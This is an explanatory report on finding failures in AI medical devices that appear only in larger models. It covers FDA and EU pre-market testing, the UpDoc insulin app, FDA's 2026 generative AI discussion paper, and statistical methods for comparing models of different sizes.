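# Detecting Capability-Dependent Failures in AI Medical Devices Before Deployment

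## What capability-dependent failures are and how medical AI is approved

A capability-dependent failure is an error that is absent or rare in weaker AI models but appears or becomes common in stronger ones. The idea comes from research on general-purpose language models, such as those behind chatbots, and it matters in medicine because companies have begun to build medical devices on those models. An AI medical device can be software alone, such as a program that flags a suspected stroke on a brain scan or an app that tells a patient how much insulin to take. Before selling such a device in the United States or Europe, its maker usually has to give a regulator, or an assessor the regulator recognises, evidence that it is safe and works. This evidence, called pre-market validation, comes from tests of one particular version of the device.

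An AI medical device can change after it has been tested. Suppose a company validates a device that answers patients' questions about their medicines using a language model with 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. A year later, the company may switch to a model with 70 billion parameters, or keep the same model and raise its reasoning budget, so that the device does more calculation before each answer. The supplier of the base model, the general model underneath the device, may also replace it without being asked. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, invited comments on this last case in August 2026, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a summary by a regulatory consultancy. After any of these changes, the company's test results are for a version of the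 device that its customers no longer use.

A device does not cross a capability threshold if its model stays fixed. Any error the model makes today was already there on the day of testing, so if the tests missed it, the tests were at fault. In some models, however, the amount of reasoning varies from question to question, so even a fixed device uses a range of computing power. The danger is in applying evidence about one model to another, especially in assuming that a stronger model must be at least as safe in every situation as the weaker one that passed.

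Finding a failure, attributing it to model size, and predicting it are easily confused, but they need different evidence. Finding a failure means showing that the device gets some kind of case wrong too often. This requires the device and enough cases of that kind, but not an explanation of why it fails. Attributing the failure to size means showing that size caused it, rather than something else that changed along with size. This requires comparing models that differ only in size, which is hard because a supplier's larger model has often also had newer training data and different safety training. Predicting a failure means estimating, from results at other sizes, how often a model will fail at a size that nobody has yet tested.

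A regulator reviewing a finished device only needs to know whether it fails. The manufacturer also needs attribution, the cause of the failure, when deciding whether to go back to the smaller model or rewrite the instructions. Prediction matters when someone proposes using old tests in place of new ones.

### Size, compute and failure rates

A model's size is its number of parameters. A model family is a set of models of several sizes that share a name and have broadly similar designs and training. According to *A roadmap for medical large language models* (Sha, Yu and colleagues, 2026), Meta's Llama family has ranged across its generations from roughly 7 billion to 405 billion parameters. A size sweep tests several sizes of one family on the same cases.

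A model's parameter count can be ambiguous or unknown. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, the word or piece of a word that a model handles at one step. It is larger than any Llama model in the review by total parameters, but smaller than a 70-billion-parameter Llama by the number it uses per token. Sha and colleagues could give no figure for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, because OpenAI did not report one. A device maker who rents access to a closed model may therefore not know the model's size, and has to rank versions by something else, such as price or benchmark scores.

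Compute is the amount of calculation used. Training compute is used to make the model, and inference-time compute is used to produce an answer. A larger reasoning budget means more inference-time compute. Models of the same size can differ in training compute. Llama 2 and Llama 3 both include a 70-billion-parameter model, but Sha and colleagues list 2 trillion tokens of training text for Llama 2 and 15 trillion for Llama 3. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens, so the newer model took about seven and a half times as much calculation to train. A maker who replaced the older model with the newer one could truthfully report no change in parameter count.

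Failures also need a denominator. A stratum is a defined group of cases, such as one condition, one patient group or one type of question. Write $f_k(s)$ for the failure rate in stratum $k$ at size $s$: the share of cases in that group that the device gets wrong when its model has size $s$ and everything else about the deployed configuration (the device as users meet it, with its instructions, retrieved documents, tools and safeguards) stays the same. The letter $s$ can equally stand for training compute or inference-time compute, as long as only one of them moves at a time. If stratum $k$ makes up a share $w_k$ of all cases, the overall failure rate is the weighted sum

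$$F(s) = \sum_k w_k f_k(s).$$

A threshold effect is a sharp change in a failure rate over a narrow range of size or compute. Device makers worry about the case where $f_k(s)$ is near zero below some size and substantial above it. The tester has to set numerical values for "near zero" and "substantial" in each stratum before looking at the results, because a 1% failure rate may be tolerable for clumsy wording but not for insulin doses.

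The curve can take shapes other than a threshold. The invented figures below show the percentage of cases in a single stratum that four sizes of one model family get wrong.

| Shape of the curve | 1 billion | 8 billion | 70 billion | 400 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 12 |
| Steadily worsening | 1 | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| U-shaped | 2 | 9 | 11 | 3 |

If the failure rate follows a step, a maker who has tested only the three smaller models sees a flat line and has no warning. The steadily worsening curve is a case of inverse scaling, in which larger models do worse than smaller ones on some task. It is the easiest to handle because the trend is visible early and extending it roughly predicts the next value. The U-shaped curve is named for accuracy, which falls and then recovers, so the failure rate rises and then falls. Someone who compares only the smallest and largest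 models sees almost no difference and misses the higher failure rate in between, while someone who extrapolates from the three smaller models wrongly expects the largest to be worse still. There is little direct evidence on how often clinical failures follow any of these curves.

### A model that is better on average and worse for some patients

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a device's maker moves to a larger model. In 98% of cases the larger model cuts failures from 4% to 2%, but in the remaining 2% it raises them from 1% to 15%. The smaller group might be patients with kidney disease, for whom the usual dose of many drugs is too high. The same arithmetic applies to any device used on a mixed group of patients. The results for 10,000 cases are as follows.

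| Stratum | Cases | Failures, smaller model | Failures, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large stratum | 9,800 | 392 (4%) | 196 (2%) |
| Small stratum | 200 | 2 (1%) | 30 (15%) |
| All cases | 10,000 | 394 (3.94%) | 226 (2.26%) |

The overall failure rate falls by more than two fifths, so a test report that gave only that rate would show a clear success. But a patient in the small stratum faces fifteen times the former risk. The overall rate is a very poor way to detect this, because with the large stratum at 2%, the failure rate in the small one could rise to 99% before the overall rate returned to its old level of 3.94%.

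The update removes 196 failures from the large stratum and adds 28 to the small one, so it does net harm only if a failure in the small stratum is, on average, more than seven times as harmful as one in the large stratum. That ratio is easy to believe if the large stratum's failures are slightly muddled explanations and the small stratum's are overdoses in kidney patients. Even then, the maker could do better than keep the old model by sending the 2% of cases in the small stratum to the smaller model and the rest to the larger one, which would leave 198 failures, fewer than either model alone. This works only if the maker has found the stratum and the device can recognise a case that belongs to it.

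In the example, the rise in the rate from 1% to 15% reveals a failure, but it does not establish that model size is responsible, since the new model may differ from the old in many other ways. It also does not show how the rate changes with size. Two points fit a step, a steady slope or the rising side of a hump equally well, and each implies something different about the next larger model.

### How a device reaches the market

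FDA sorts devices into Class I (low risk), Class II (moderate risk) and Class III (high risk), and the class largely determines how much the maker has to prove. Most AI devices are Class II and reach the market through a 510(k) notification, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). In a 510(k), the maker shows that the device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on the market, in its intended use, technological characteristics and test performance. A novel device of low or moderate risk can take the De Novo route, and once FDA grants the request, later devices can claim equivalence to the new device. BioSpace's *How AI-enabled Software as Medical Devices are Reshaping Regulatory Routes and Medicine* gives this as one reason 510(k)s are increasingly open to AI products. Class III devices need premarket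 approval, which requires clinical evidence.

The 510(k) is thus itself a way of applying evidence about one product to another. Kim (2026), in *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI*, reports that 96% of AI devices have come through it, and argues that substantial equivalence is incompatible with machine learning because an engineer cannot compare statistical models part by part, as one can with mechanisms. Kim overstates the case in describing the route as designed to eliminate safety and efficacy testing, because equivalence claims do rest on some performance tests. FDA also does not treat similarity to cleared products as sufficient. In April 2026 it refused to exempt certain radiology software from the 510(k) requirement. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* reports that its reasons included that performance varies between devices and that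 earlier clearances of similar products do not remove the need for review. The matter may not be settled, since FDA's *CDRH New* (2026), the agency's log of device news, lists a further notice about exempting such software on 16 September.

The recent clearance of UpDoc shows what equivalence can look like when a device includes a language model. The app gives adults with type 2 diabetes their insulin instructions, following a plan that a clinician has set. Its predicate was d-Nav, an older insulin-dose calculator with no chat function. According to the law firm McGuireWoods, the company describes UpDoc as the first cleared software device with a patient-facing large language model. FDA's clearance documents refer only to a "Conversation Service". The maker tested the software, its cybersecurity and its ease of use, but did no clinical testing. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination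 Decision Summary* for UpDoc requires the dosing logic to remain deterministic through any change FDA approved in advance, so that the same inputs always yield the same dose. The language model can still affect the dose, because patients can report their blood sugar by talking to the app. If a new model misrecorded the number, the fixed rules would be applied to the wrong figure.

A maker that changes the model in a cleared device may need a new clearance. In its clearance letter for UpDoc, FDA (2025) restates the general rule that a new 510(k) is necessary for a major change in intended use, or for a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device". Changes listed in a predetermined change control plan, which FDA authorises along with the device, are exempt, but UpDoc's plan does not list replacing the language model. Because the rule covers changes that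 "could" affect safety or effectiveness, the maker has to judge before filing anything whether a different model might behave differently in ways that matter. For a capability-dependent failure, this means predicting the behaviour of a model of a size the maker may never have tested.

The European Union has no central agency that clears devices. Under its Medical Device Regulation, the maker attaches a CE mark after a conformity assessment, and for all but the lowest-risk products an independent organisation called a notified body checks the evidence. Great Britain has a similar system under the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, with "approved bodies" and a UKCA mark. It also accepts many CE-marked devices.

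In the European process, the maker states the device's intended use, identifies the hazards that follow from it, estimates their probability and severity, adds controls and then monitors the device on the market. Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2025) argue in *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* that language models fit this sequence badly. They imagine a tool that helps general practitioners decide whom to refer for suspected lung cancer. One doctor asks it to look for signs of cancer on an X-ray. Another asks it to rule out a lung abscess, and it answers, although nobody validated it for that. This is a thought experiment, but it shows a difficulty for any test by strata. Testers choose the strata from the intended use, and a device that accepts free text will also receive cases outside them.

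Device regulators do not review all clinical AI. The US legal definition of a medical device excludes administrative and general wellness software. It also excludes software that gives recommendations to health professionals if, among other conditions, the professional can independently review the basis for them. A hospital may well use a language model that has had no pre-market review.

### Which devices are on the market

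FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries after its update of 4 September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* gives an earlier total of 1,451. Annual authorisations rose from 18 in 2016 to 235 in 2024, by Kim's count. FDA compiles the list from public information, so the true total may be somewhat higher.

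Most of these products are narrow systems that read images. When the total was just over 1,500, BioSpace reported that radiology accounted for 76% of authorisations, cardiovascular devices for 10% and neurology for 4%. *How AI is used in FDA-authorized medical devices* (Singh, Bapna and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 1,016 authorisations and found that the most common use was quantitative image analysis, such as measuring a structure on a scan. None of those devices used a large language model. A narrow image reader can also get worse when its maker replaces the network inside it, but its inputs and outputs are few and known in advance, so the strata are far easier to list.

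Even for these simpler products, the evidence is often limited. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registries and journals for every AI device that FDA had cleared by 5 December 2025. Only 34 were linked to a registered prospective trial, and 3 had been evaluated on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. The lack of a trial does not make a device unsafe, but it often leaves a maker who changes the model with no clinical result for the old version to compare with the new one.

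It is hard to establish how many authorised devices contain a language model. The Congressional Research Service wrote in June 2026 that FDA did not appear to have authorised any generative AI device, meaning one that produces new text or images, and The Medical Futurist repeated the point in September. Both either overlook UpDoc or do not count devices like it, in which a language model handles the conversation and fixed rules set the dose. In 2025, FDA said on the page for its list, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, that it planned to tag products that use foundation models, another name for base models.

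More such products are on the way. In 2026 FDA gave at least three generative devices breakthrough designation, which speeds up development and review but does not permit sale. One is a patient-facing application from RecovryAI. The other two, Cognita Chest X-Ray and Aidoc's First Read, draft radiology reports for a radiologist to check (Mondaq, *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*). Until such devices have been in use for some time, most evidence about model size and clinical failure will have to come from studies of general-purpose models answering medical questions.

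## The case for testing the finished device

Too much insulin does a patient the same harm whether the bad advice came from the size of the model, a badly written instruction or an outdated document that the device retrieved. Arguably, then, a regulator should test exactly what the company will sell, and need not know where any threshold lies. The regulator has to establish that $f_k(s_1)$, the failure rate in stratum $k$ at the size the company is about to ship, is acceptably low in every stratum that matters. Failure rates at other sizes don't affect the patient. If failures jump somewhere between 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, a device built on the 70-billion-parameter model is above the jump, and tests of that device will show the higher rate. If the company later changes the model, it tests again.

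The base model is a poor guide to how the finished device will behave. Safeguards can block errors that the base model makes, and badly written instructions can cause new ones. So even solid evidence that models of a certain size fail at a task would not show whether a particular device fails at it. Testing the finished device also requires no help from the supplier, which may keep the model's size secret. A rule based on parameter counts would be hard to apply in that case.

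This argument holds only if the tests include the kind of case the device gets wrong, and if somebody repeats them whenever the device changes.

### FDA's discussion paper of August 2026

The fullest official account of how such testing might work is FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a 30-page discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. The paper is not guidance or policy, and FDA states that it does not convey even the agency's proposed expectations about evidence. It also leaves open whether FDA has the legal power to do what it describes. FDA eventually aims to issue formal guidance, according to an interview with its digital health director that Mondaq cites, but that may be far off. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points to FDA's 2019 discussion paper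 on AI devices, which was followed by an action plan in 2021 and the main guidance documents years after that.

FDA would evaluate "the final user-facing device, as configured and intended to be deployed" (quoted in Eglovitch, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, 2026), not the base model or any other component alone. The law firm WSGR explains that prompts, retrieved material, guardrails, workflow and the user interface can all change how a device performs, so benchmark scores for the base model are unlikely to show that the device is competent.

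The amount of evidence a device needs would depend on its place on a grid with two axes. The first axis is what the device does. Devices at the low end only give information, such as a risk score for heart disease. Devices at the next level direct action, for instance by urging someone to seek emergency care. Devices at the third level act under a clinician's supervision, and those at the high end act with full autonomy. The second axis is how much harm would follow if someone relied on a wrong output, from limited to severe.

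In FDA examples reported by Innolitics, suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low on the grid. Advising a patient with chest pain whether to go to hospital ranks high, as does advising on a change of basal insulin, although in both cases the device only gives information. A device that prescribes antibiotics on its own for confirmed strep throat carries less risk than one that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. FDA would look at the substance of the output, so an instruction would still count as one if the device added "talk to your doctor". A patient-facing device may rank higher than the same device used by a clinician, because patients are less able to check the answer. Sending too many people to hospital counts as a harm, as does sending too few.

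Neither axis measures how capable the model is. An insulin adviser with 8 billion parameters would sit in the same square as one with 400 billion. If only the finished device matters, that is appropriate, since the two would face the same tests and either could fail them. But makers cannot yet tell what would be required of a device in a given square. Covington notes that FDA has neither matched levels of evidence to regions of the grid nor explained how the grid relates to Classes I, II and III. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), also asks for objective criteria with worked examples, but warns that sharp boundaries would encourage companies to design products around the boundaries rather than the risk.

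### Benchmarks and clinical confirmation

FDA describes two stages of pre-market testing. In the first, benchmarking, the maker runs the finished device through a large set of standard cases outside patient care. FDA suggests ten elements, and a maker would use the ones that suit the device's purpose and risk. The table summarizes Innolitics' account of these elements.

| Group | Element | What the tests would look for |
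|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising danger and escalating | Delay in sending a worsening patient for help, false reassurance, needless referral |
| Safety | Staying within scope | Drift outside the intended use under hostile prompts, emotional pressure or long conversations; refusing legitimate requests |
| Safety | Calibration and deferral | False confidence where the evidence is disputed or out of date |
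| Clinical proficiency | Clinical knowledge | Errors on current guidelines, contraindications, drug interactions and special populations |
| Clinical proficiency | Gathering and analysing information | Missing follow-up questions, incomplete lists of possible diagnoses, settling on one too early |
| Clinical proficiency | Calculation and measurement | Errors in doses adjusted for weight or kidney function, in unit conversions, or in spotting implausible values |
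| Clinical proficiency | Communication | Language the patient cannot follow, lack of empathy, coercion, encouragement of over-reliance |
| Generalisability | Robustness | Different answers when the tester repeats, rewords or reorders the input |
| Generalisability | Subgroup performance | Differences by demographic group, dialect, accent or literacy |
| Agentic conduct | Planning and acting over several steps | Unsafe plans, unnoticed tool errors, irreversible actions without a human check |

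The list is broad enough to catch some capability-dependent failures even if nobody suspects that model size is involved. In the previous section's invented example, a larger model did better overall but much worse for kidney patients. A test of doses adjusted for kidney function would probably expose that if kidney patients had their own pass mark. With only an overall pass mark, the larger model would pass by a wider margin than the smaller one.

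The source of the pass marks therefore matters as much as the choice of cases, and FDA has offered little guidance on it. FDA would have makers fix their methods and acceptance criteria in advance and use graders, whether people or language models, that are independent of both the maker and the model's developer. But Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, objects that FDA does not discuss how makers should derive the criteria for a device whose outputs vary. She says this discussion arguably should have come before any discussion of risk or assessment. Lenz also points out that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially new names for verification and validation, the two kinds of testing that device makers already do.

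FDA acknowledges that public benchmarks have weaknesses. The questions may have appeared in a model's training data, most models may already score near the top, and the cases may not resemble the patients who will use the device. According to WSGR, FDA is considering whether qualified outside bodies could keep test sets confidential. FDA also invites comment on artificial cases and simulated patients. A confidential test set would be especially useful when a supplier releases a new base model, because newer models usually have more recent training data, which is more likely to include published questions.

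The second stage, clinical confirmation, tests the device in real or realistic conditions. FDA gives five approaches in order of increasing rigour and exposure of patients:

1. In a retrospective evaluation, the maker runs the device on data from past patients, with synthetic cases where real ones are scarce.
2. In a shadow deployment, the device runs alongside live care and the maker records its outputs, but nobody uses them to treat a patient.
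3. In standardised patient interactions, trained actors play patients and talk to the device.
4. In clinician adjudication, clinicians judge the device's work on real cases, with or without blinding.
5. In a prospective study, the maker enrols patients and follows what happens when the device is in use, sometimes in a randomised trial.

FDA does not think every device needs the last of these. For questions with no single correct answer, it suggests comparing the device with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with a median clinician. It also asks whether it is sometimes fairer to compare the device with the care a patient would otherwise get, which may be a long wait for a specialist or no care at all. It leaves some questions to commenters, including how many cases each approach needs.

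The order of the five approaches does not reflect how well each one finds failures that nobody expected. Retrospective and shadow tests use inputs from real patients, so they can contain strata that no test writer thought of. But neither can test a full conversation, because a patient's second message depends on the device's first reply, which the patients in these tests never saw. Actors can respond to what the device tells them, but they play cases that somebody has written. Only the prospective study includes both unplanned cases and real exchanges, and makers have the most reason to avoid it.

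### Examining a device as one examines a doctor

FDA's reason for sampling is that a device that accepts free text has too many possible inputs for traditional testing. Doctors can't be tested on every possible case either, so medicine relies on examinations, supervised practice and later reassessment. FDA is considering a "competency-based" approach modeled on this system and cites three recent proposals.

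Bakul Patel of Google and David Blumenthal of Harvard argued in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2026 that current device frameworks "are ill equipped" to judge generative tools. They want oversight that resembles the training and certification of clinicians, with supervised practice and regular assessment, according to Craven's *Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI health tools* (2026). Google develops base models, so it has a stake in the outcome. Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel argued for licensing in *JAMA* the same year. They think licensing matters most for systems that set their own goals, plan the steps and carry them out without supervision, according to Penn LDI's *AI Chatbot Boosts HPV Vaccine Intent–But Effects Fade*. Freyer and colleagues published the third proposal in *Nature Medicine* in 2025.

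The analogy is weakest for capability-dependent failures. An examiner can infer a doctor's competence from a sample of questions because medical schools have long experience of which abilities doctors tend to have together. A doctor who can adjust a dose for kidney disease can almost certainly convert milligrams to micrograms. There is much less reason to expect that of a language model, or to expect a new model to have the same strengths and gaps as its predecessor. The doctor who starts work is also the one who took the examination, whereas a supplier can replace the model inside a licensed device overnight. Supporters can reply that each new model should be examined again. That would address the replacement, but the new examination would still be a sample, with questions chosen by designers who had some idea of where candidates go wrong.

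FDA received more than 500 comments with a wide variety of advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device manufacturers and base-model developers, filed on the last day, 19 October. It opposes broad claims of "competency" and wants makers to test the specific tasks a device must perform, such as recognising when to escalate. It also wants the evaluation to identify where a system is and isn't reliable. This is arguably better than a general certificate of competence for detecting a failure confined to one stratum, because makers would have to report results by task. The Chamber also asked FDA for examples of when shadow testing is reliable enough to support a review.

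Commentators disagree on whether FDA could adopt any of this under existing law. Mondaq's *FDA's Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* says the approach would almost certainly need new statutes. Lenz thinks the pre-market parts fit within existing processes and only the post-market controls may need new powers.

### When the model changes

A regulator that relies on testing the finished device has to require new tests when the model changes. FDA's main tool for changes that a maker can foresee is the predetermined change control plan, and its final guidance of August 2025 covers what a plan contains. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* explains that an update listed in the plan does not need a new submission, but only if the maker follows the plan's steps for data, training, testing, labelling, cybersecurity and deployment.

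That arrangement doesn't obviously prevent a maker from listing "replace the base model" as a planned change and promising to repeat the benchmarks. But the maker has to specify the tests before the replacement exists, so they can only cover failures the maker already knows to look for. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) makes the related point that changes to generative devices may be hard to specify fully in advance. This kind of plan suits changes with few possible effects, such as adding a new brand of insulin to a list.

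Changes that the supplier makes are harder still, because the device maker may not know about them. FDA asks how makers should detect such changes and judge their effect. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that FDA is considering responses to modifications in general that range from a note in the maker's quality records to FDA authorisation before the change takes effect. Contracts can require notice of an update, and some suppliers let customers stay on a fixed version. Innolitics has proposed rerunning a performance test every night to detect unannounced changes. This would catch changes that affect the test scores but miss a new model that differed only on untested cases.

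Senator Bill Cassidy has released a draft bill, the PATIENT AI Act, that would authorize FDA to evaluate software modifications on a rolling basis, according to ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight*. This might bring newer models to patients sooner, but it would not by itself determine which tests they must pass.

### Would anyone have to disclose the model's size?

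FDA's answer to secrecy about base models is a voluntary master file, through which a developer would give FDA confidential information about its model. Device makers could refer to the file in their own applications with the developer's permission. The file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and each maker would still have to provide evidence for its own device. Hall Render lists the suggested contents: architecture, the origin of the training data, supported uses, known limitations and failure modes, health benchmarks, results by subgroup, guardrails, commitments about updates and the availability of audit logs.

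Parameter count and training compute are not on that list. A developer might include the number of parameters under "architecture", but two models with the same architecture can differ fiftyfold in size. Even a complete file would go to FDA and not to the device maker, who decides whether to return to a smaller model. FDA recognises that developers have "limited incentive to disclose" and asks what would make the scheme useful.

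FDA's ideas also would not make a change in model size, by itself, a trigger for new tests. WSGR mentions changes to the underlying model or to the deployment architecture among the events that might prompt a maker to repeat the benchmarks. Moving from 8 billion to 70 billion parameters would clearly qualify as a change of model. Raising the reasoning budget might not, since it only increases the compute the same model uses at inference. A maker could avoid the ambiguity by retesting after any change to the deployed configuration, including the reasoning budget.

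The European Union goes further on disclosure. Its AI Act of 2024 requires developers of general-purpose models to document the number of parameters and the computing power used in training, and to give both to the authorities on request. They must also tell companies that build on the model how many parameters it has, but not how much computing power its training used. Some open-source models are exempt from these duties. The rules are not part of device law, so a device maker that receives the parameter count does not have to act on it. Under the Medical Device Regulation, the notified body must approve any change to a device it has certified if the change could affect safety or performance, whether or not the parameter count changed.

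Great Britain's device rules also depend on how substantial a change is and set no threshold for model size. In 2023, its regulator, the FDA and Health Canada jointly published principles for predetermined change control plans. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, through which national regulators try to align their rules, published ten principles of good machine learning practice in January 2025. These include testing under clinically relevant conditions and monitoring deployed models, but have no separate provision for model size. So a European maker may know more than an American one about what is inside its device, but both have to judge for themselves whether a larger model needs new evidence.

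### What the public record shows for UpDoc

FDA's clearance of the insulin app UpDoc in December 2025 shows how far current practice is from the testing FDA now describes. FDA's decision summary lists both non-clinical performance and clinical studies as "Not applicable".

The summary does report two other kinds of evidence. In usability studies, patients with type 2 diabetes and clinicians carried out the app's critical tasks, and FDA concluded that they could do so without use errors that might endanger a patient. The patients varied in their experience with technology and in how well they managed their diabetes. The maker also supplied software documentation at the level FDA expects when a fault could seriously affect patient safety. The documentation included a risk analysis and test protocols for the expected use scenarios.

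Some of those scenarios may well have involved the language model, and the usability participants presumably talked to it. But the summary does not name the model or give the number of participants or test cases, an error rate, or results by type of patient. So an outsider cannot tell how often the app mishears a blood sugar reading, or whether it does so more often with some accents. If UpDoc changed its language model, outsiders would have no published figure to compare the new version with.

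The change control plan is stricter. It covers changes to default values, insulin products, dosing features, the interface and methods of data entry. For any of these changes, the maker has to pass all of its automated tests. Data that arrive by a new route, such as another company's glucose monitor, must match manually entered values exactly, with no errors in unit conversion. A comparable test of the conversation would check spoken readings against what the app recorded. It would take little effort to run on each new language model and would address the most obvious way the model could affect a dose.

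Confining UpDoc's language model to conversation is a good safeguard, because no change of model can alter the dosing formula. It would therefore be unfair to say that FDA ignored the model. But the same restriction makes UpDoc weak evidence about devices in which the model's judgement reaches the patient or the clinician. Some imaging devices have more informative records. Innolitics' *Foundation Models in AI SaMD*, a survey of FDA's public summaries, includes two from the company Aidoc that describe systems based on a foundation model. It also includes one from Qure.ai in which the maker reports replacing the network that encodes the X-ray with one of a different design. These descriptions do not give the models' sizes.

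### What a pass implies about the next model

Suppose a device has undergone all the testing FDA describes and passed in every stratum at model size $s_1$. This result implies nothing about its failure rate at a larger size $s_2$ without an assumption about how $f_k$ behaves between the two sizes. We also cannot tell from it whether the model is far from any threshold or just short of one.

Someone who favours testing only the finished device can accept this and reply that the larger model should be tested when it arrives. This works for failures already on the list. Kidney patients would have their own pass mark, the larger model would fall short of it, and the maker would hold back the update without ever learning whether size was the cause. This is probably the most common kind of case a careful maker will meet.

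The answer works less well for errors that a device can make only because its model has become more capable. Suppose an insulin app's first language model cannot read handwriting. When a patient photographs a note from the clinic, the app asks them to type in the dose, which is inconvenient but safe. The next model is larger and can read the note, but in a few cases out of a hundred it misreads a 1 as a 7. The original benchmark contains no handwritten notes, because the old model could not read them. The maker would re-benchmark the updated device "against the same capabilities", a phrase Innolitics quotes from FDA, and the device would pass.

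Running recent patients' inputs through the new version would do better, since some patients will have sent photographs anyway. But re-benchmarking repeats only the first stage of FDA's scheme, so the maker would have to choose to repeat some clinical confirmation as well. Otherwise, somebody has to compare the two models, identify what the new one can do that the old one could not, and write test cases for that.

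## The case for comparing models of different sizes

A test of one model yields a single point on the curve $f_k(s)$. If a device built on a 70-billion-parameter model gets 15% of its kidney cases wrong, the tester has found a failure but cannot tell whether an 8-billion-parameter model would make the same mistakes. To distinguish a failure tied to size from any other, the tester has to run models of several sizes on the same cases. The comparison also produces a list of the cases on which the models disagree. Someone reading that list can notice that most of the patients have kidney disease, even if nobody had thought to make kidney disease a stratum.

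### How a size sweep works

The tester starts by fixing the cases, the instructions and the scoring, so that only the model changes between runs. Keeping everything else constant is difficult. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, put the same trivia questions to eight models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, then objected to the answers to see which models would back down. The wording of the objection varied by question under a fixed rule, so every model received the same wording for a given question. Even so, lowering the numerical precision of the calculations, a common way to save computing power, changed about one result in ten. If a company compressed only its larger model because that one costs more to run, its comparison would measure the effect of compression as well as size.

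Scoring can also favour models of one size. Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) compared 61 models on medical benchmarks in *Medmarks*. In early runs, they noticed that their grader was rejecting correct answers that were in the wrong format. Smaller models ignored the formatting instructions more often, so a strict grader would have exaggerated the benefit of size.

For a medical device, the scorer also has to separate dangerous errors from safe ones. In the insulin app from the previous section, the old model asked the patient to type in a handwritten dose, while its larger replacement sometimes misread the dose. If the scorer marks both responses "wrong", the comparison shows no change. The scorer should instead record high-risk errors, meaning wrong answers that could plausibly cause meaningful clinical harm if acted on, so that only the larger model's misreading counts.

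The tester next runs every size on every case and sorts the results for each pair of models into four boxes. Here is one way the 200 kidney cases in the invented example from the first section could fall:

| | Larger model right | Larger model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller model right | 169 | 29 |
| Smaller model wrong | 1 | 1 |

Cases that only one of the two models gets right are called flips. The smaller model alone is right on $b = 29$ cases, and the larger alone on $c = 1$. With $n = 200$ cases in total, the larger model's accuracy is lower by $(b-c)/n = 28/200$, or 14 percentage points, which is the rise in failures from 1% to 15%.

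McNemar's test asks whether luck could explain the imbalance. It ignores the 170 cases on which the models agree. If the two models were equally good, each of the other 30 would be as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss, so the chance of a split at least this bad for the larger model is

$$p = \sum_{i=b}^{b+c} \binom{b+c}{i} \frac{1}{2^{\,b+c}}.$$

A split of 29 to 1 gives a $p$ of about 3 in 100 million. The size of the lead alone is not enough to judge by, since 5 to 0 gives $p = 0.03$ but 17 to 12, also a lead of five, gives 0.23. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which uses the test to compare two language models, points out that it is more powerful than a comparison of two separate samples because both models face the same easy and hard cases. A later section covers how many cases the test needs.

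A sweep of six sizes has 15 pairs to compare, which makes 750 tests across 50 strata. About 37 of those could give a $p$ below the usual cut-off of 0.05 by chance alone. One common remedy is the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. The tester ranks all $m$ values of $p$ from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank $k$ at which the value is no more than $0.05\,k/m$, and accepts the results up to that rank. This aims to keep false alarms to about 5% of the accepted results. The correction is right for deciding what to claim, but a device maker also has to decide what to investigate, and there a missed overdose is worse than a false alarm. A result below 0.05 before correction is therefore a good enough reason to test more cases of the same kind.

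Finally, the tester repeats the sweep in other model families. If larger models from several companies fail on the same stratum, the cause is less likely to be an accident in one company's training.

### A sweep of 19 models

In *On the Limits of Scale*, Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026) carried out such a sweep on 19 general-purpose vision-language models, which answer questions about images. None of the models was a medical device. They came from four families with openly released weights (Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Gemma 3 and Molmo 2) and had from 1 billion to 241 billion parameters. Each model answered 29,386 questions from eight public benchmarks, on subjects from jigsaw puzzles to organic chemistry.

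The researchers compared every pair of model sizes within a family on every subject with at least 20 questions, which made 10,434 comparisons. They counted a case of inverse scaling wherever the smaller model got at least five more questions right than the larger one, and found 375 cases, or 3.6%. In the most extreme case, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 45 jigsaw questions that a 30-billion-parameter one got wrong, while the larger model solved only 9 that the smaller one missed.

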